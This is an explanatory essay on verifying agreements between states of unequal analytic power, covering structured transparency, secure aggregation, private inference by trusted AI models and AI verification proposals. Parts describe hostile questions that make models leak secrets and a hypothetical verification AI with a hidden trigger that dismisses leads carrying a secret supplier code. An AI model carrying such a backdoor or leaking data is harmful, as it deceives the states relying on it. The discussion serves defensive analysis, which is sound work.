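If a virus escaped, a 30-day head start would be disastrous. If infections double every five days, one infected worker leads to 2⁶ = 64 cases in that time, and neighbouring countries get no warning. A head start is useful when the danger comes from other people learning of the problem, but it does harm if the danger grows by itself.

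### Agreed questions instead of raw data

Both kinds of offset leave A with a copy of everyone's records. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) describe systems that limit what anyone can compute from the data. They define structured transparency as enforcing preset rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. The secret ballot is an old example, because the public learns the total without learning how anyone voted. Similarly, a bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it.

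Trask and colleagues describe three problems that make sharing data risky. Anyone who receives a copy can use it for other purposes. It is also hard to share one fact without sharing others. For example, a driving licence that proves someone's age also shows her address. And an overseer who inspects the data on everyone's behalf could also misuse them. The laboratory pool already has the first two problems. A can keep the door logs for ever, and logs that prove nobody entered a sealed room also show when each scientist works. A common analyst would add the third problem.

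The framework has five components:

| Component | What it means | In the laboratory example |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Those who process the data can't read them | A can't read B's door logs |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the answer to the data | A total doesn't show which laboratory lost a sample |
| Input verification | Recipients can confirm where the data came from | Sealed sensors sign every reading |
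| Output verification | Recipients can confirm that the right calculation ran | Every state can check that nobody changed the software |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules alone | A new question needs the consent of all five |

A simple calculation shows how input privacy is possible. Suppose the five want to know how many samples they lost in total, without revealing any state's own number. A picks a random number from 0 to 9,999, say 7,412, adds its own three losses and passes 7,415 to B. B lost none and passes on the same number. C adds 5, D adds 1 and E adds 2. E returns 7,423 to A, which subtracts 7,412 and announces a total of 11. (If the running total passes 9,999, it starts again from 0.)

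B can't learn A's losses from the number 7,415, because the random number makes 7,415 equally likely whatever those losses are. More computing power wouldn't help, because 7,415, unlike an encrypted message, contains no information about A's losses.

This simple version has weaknesses. If B and D compare the 7,415 that C received with the 7,420 it passed on, they learn that C lost five samples. A could also announce a false total. Full systems for secure multi-party computation can split each number into random pieces, so that more parties would have to collude to uncover it, and can add proofs that everyone followed the procedure.

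The same reasoning limits what A can learn from the answers. Suppose each of the five states has 40 laboratories, and the states agree on 12 yes-or-no questions a month about each laboratory, such as whether a listed sample is missing. That makes 200 × 12 = 2,400 answers a month. By the data processing inequality, no amount of analysis can extract more than 2,400 bits from them, about as much data as 300 letters of text. C can read the answers as well as A can, although A may still learn more by combining them with its satellite images.

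Structured transparency therefore gives up equal access to everything. Brin wanted citizens to be able to look through any camera, including those in the police station. Under structured transparency, the parties would agree that nobody may view the footage, but everyone may learn whether an officer struck a prisoner. All parties would receive the same answers, and the stronger party would lose most of its advantage because it would have so little to analyse.

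The drawback is that nobody can make an unplanned discovery. Kitov could search the seismic archive with a new method because the records were available, and Ukrainian volunteers can investigate a kind of fraud that nobody foresaw when the platform opened. But if the five states ask only about missing samples, they will not find out that a laboratory is growing an unlisted virus.

Choosing the questions also gives a party power. A has the best analysts, so it probably knows best which harmless-sounding questions would reveal the most about B and which would embarrass A. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that a system can enforce its rules perfectly and still serve bad ends, and say one must always ask "ideal for whom?" False records are another weakness, because a state can hide a loss by altering its inventory before the calculation starts. An outsider with the raw data might notice that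 the inventory did not match the door logs.

### Private answers from language models

Many useful questions can't be answered just by adding up numbers. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, proposes using a capable AI model as a trusted third party. The model would read everyone's private data, give only permitted answers and retain nothing afterwards.

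Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a small version. Their models run inside hardware that outside software can't read and that issues a signed record of which program ran. A hostile question could still get a model to reveal secrets in its answer, and without further protection, between about half and all of these attacks succeeded. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model to check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. These changes cut leaks to between 0 and 5 percent.

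Even a small chance of a leak per question can matter if one party can ask many questions. If each hostile question has a 2 percent chance of revealing a secret, independently of the others, then 100 questions have an 87 percent chance of revealing at least one. A state with ten times the analytic capacity can also design better hostile questions. The five states would need to limit both the number of questions and who may write them.

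Private answers are also slow. In the tests, checking an answer took about nine seconds and rewriting it took another 29. The system read every record in a database for every question, to avoid revealing which one contained the answer, and took two to three seconds per record. At two seconds per record, one machine would need 23 days to search a million records. Purely cryptographic methods are far slower. Earlier systems needed about five minutes for each token a model produced, or over eight hours for a 100-token answer. Duddu and He tested only small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their system also requires everyone to trust the company that made the hardware.

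Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already demonstrated how several organisations can inspect code and then run it on one another's private data. Harack thinks the confidential-computing hardware behind such demonstrations is probably good enough for commercial AI models, but would not rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China. That is a serious weakness here, because the hardware most needs to keep out the strongest state.

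*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests doing the most sensitive calculations in a data centre in a neutral country, where both sides inspect the building, the machines and the code. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy all the computer memory there. If automated tests can't settle a question, human assessors could look at selected data and report only a single yes or no. Nobody could erase the secrets from the assessors' memories, so Harack and colleagues consider restrictions on them ranging from a ban on some jobs to years of living in isolation, though they doubt that the harshest would usually be workable.

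### An AI analyst built by the strongest state

An AI system could also serve as the common analyst for the five states, at a lower cost than a large office. But state A is best able to build it, and the others have good reason not to trust A.

Something similar has come up in biological arms control. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would develop an AI system "that everyone can trust" to check whether countries were obeying the Biological Weapons Convention. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such a system could help the treaty's members collect, compare and interpret information, but can't create a verification regime they have not agreed to. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) is more sceptical.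 It notes that Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject and offered little substance, after more than two decades of American opposition to verification under the treaty.

Crude bias in A's system is easy to expose. Suppose the system catches 90 percent of breaches in the other states but only 60 percent at A's own laboratories. The other states could test it with 20 invented breaches in records that look like A's. A fair system would catch 18 on average, while the biased one would catch 18 or more in only 0.4 percent of such tests.

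A hidden trigger would be much harder to find. The system might dismiss any lead that contains a particular supplier code, which A uses only when it has something to hide. The others don't know the code, so their invented breaches won't include it and the system could pass thousands of tests. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that even when states develop verification tools together, one of them might insert such a backdoor, though the difficulty of doing this unnoticed would vary greatly between tools.

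*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that rivals might jointly build an "evaluations bot" to test AI models, but only if they can make it competent, trustworthy and hard to attack. Joint development would give even the parties with less analytic capacity a chance to inspect the bot's training data and code.

The weaker states could also build a second system and investigate anything that either one flags. If theirs catches only 30 percent of breaches, the group will still rely mainly on A's system to detect breaches at B, C, D and E. But if A has tampered with its system to hide its own breaches, a breach at A has only a 30 percent chance of detection. An open-weight model from outside the group might do better, provided the five trust its developer more than they trust A.

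### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

Governments might one day use similar arrangements to check whether others are following rules on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six ways to verify rules on projects that use thousands of advanced AI chips for months. The three technical methods are security features in the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper focuses on how to do the checking rather than which organisations should do it.

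They deal with unequal capacity most directly when they discuss intelligence. They suggest that a state with weak intelligence agencies could rely on stronger states. In an agreement that included the United States and China, a third country might trust each of them to watch the other, because each would have a strong interest in catching the other's violations. This could work well while the two are rivals, but if they secretly agreed to ignore each other's violations, the third country might never find out.

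Some of the safeguards that Baker and colleagues propose would narrow the analytic gap, even though they have other purposes. All parties would use the same simple monitoring devices, with open designs that everyone has inspected. The data could go to computers that both sides guard and that release very little information. Several parties would have to approve any enforcement built into the hardware, which would limit the strongest state's ability to act alone.

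The tests that run on those computers could remain unequal. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a state has built a forbidden model. A strong verifier's tests catch 90 percent of such models, a weak verifier's catch 30 percent, and neither ever flags a permitted model. After a pass, the remaining chance of a violation is

0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1 percent for the strong verifier

0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 7.2 percent for the weak verifier

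Both verifiers receive the same one-word answer, but it is much less useful to the weak one. The weak verifier may also be unable to borrow better tests because, as Harack points out, a verifier may need to keep its tests secret so that developers can't train models just to pass them.

Baker and colleagues also consider AI auditors, which could design new tests as they go. The parties could wipe an AI auditor's memory, which they can't do with a human inspector. In 2025 they were unsure when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this. Models have become much more capable since then, so trusting AI auditors is probably now harder than making them capable enough.

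Harack and colleagues discuss letting states inspect one another by sending groups of experts, but take no position on whether an international institution is desirable. That choice matters a great deal to a state with few experts of its own, because without an institution it may have nobody to interpret the evidence.

Most other proposals also focus on getting reliable evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would make a record of a data centre's traffic that both sides could trust, and leaves the analysis of that record to later steps. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would add tamper-resistant mechanisms to AI chips so that the hardware could do some of a neutral inspector's work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) states that it does not cover how the United States and China would check each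 other's enforcement.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) comes closer to a common analyst by proposing an international body, modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would set standards and audit disputed cases. A public call for limits on AI had demanded independent evaluation before a model's release, backed by an international body that could certify compliance, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that the 20 jurisdictions had not adopted this.

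These proposals would do a lot to ensure that rivals can trust the same evidence, but they contain much less about what happens if one side understands it better.

### The case for an unequal watcher

A wide analytic gap may be no bad thing if the stronger party looks for dangers that threaten everyone. In the laboratory example, the chance that at least one state finds a breach at B in a given month is

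1 − (1 − 500/800) × (1 − 50/800)³ = 69 percent

If the five agreed to limit A to the same 50 leads as everyone else, they would be equal but much more likely to miss the start of a pandemic, because the chance of detecting it would fall to 23 percent.

A could help even if it were selfish. Suppose it reports only 40 percent of what it finds and saves the rest for bargaining. The chance that some state either reports B's breach or finds it independently is then about 38 percent, well above 23 percent. But the chance that A has found the breach and is keeping it secret is 0.6 × 500/800 = 37.5 percent. A could then blackmail B, though B's neighbours would still be safer than without A.

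This is a strong argument against equalising by weakening the best analyst, at least where everyone fears the same thing. It is weaker for surveillance of people, because a government that identifies an anonymous critic protects nobody else by doing so. It also depends on the watcher being competent, since a confident but mistaken accusation from the strongest state could do more damage than one from a state that nobody fears.

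The other difficulty is the watcher's own conduct. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a country with far more powerful AI than its rivals might commit to not abusing those rivals. It notes that such commitments could make the country easier for adversaries to coerce, and that proving claims about an AI system to other governments still involves unsolved technical problems.

The five states could keep A's full capacity and have A watch the other four, while those four pool all their effort on A. A would have a 63 percent chance of detecting a breach at B, and the four would almost certainly detect a breach at A, provided they shared the work properly. A might still hide what it found, but blackmailing B would be riskier when B and its partners knew at least as much about A's laboratories as A knew about theirs.
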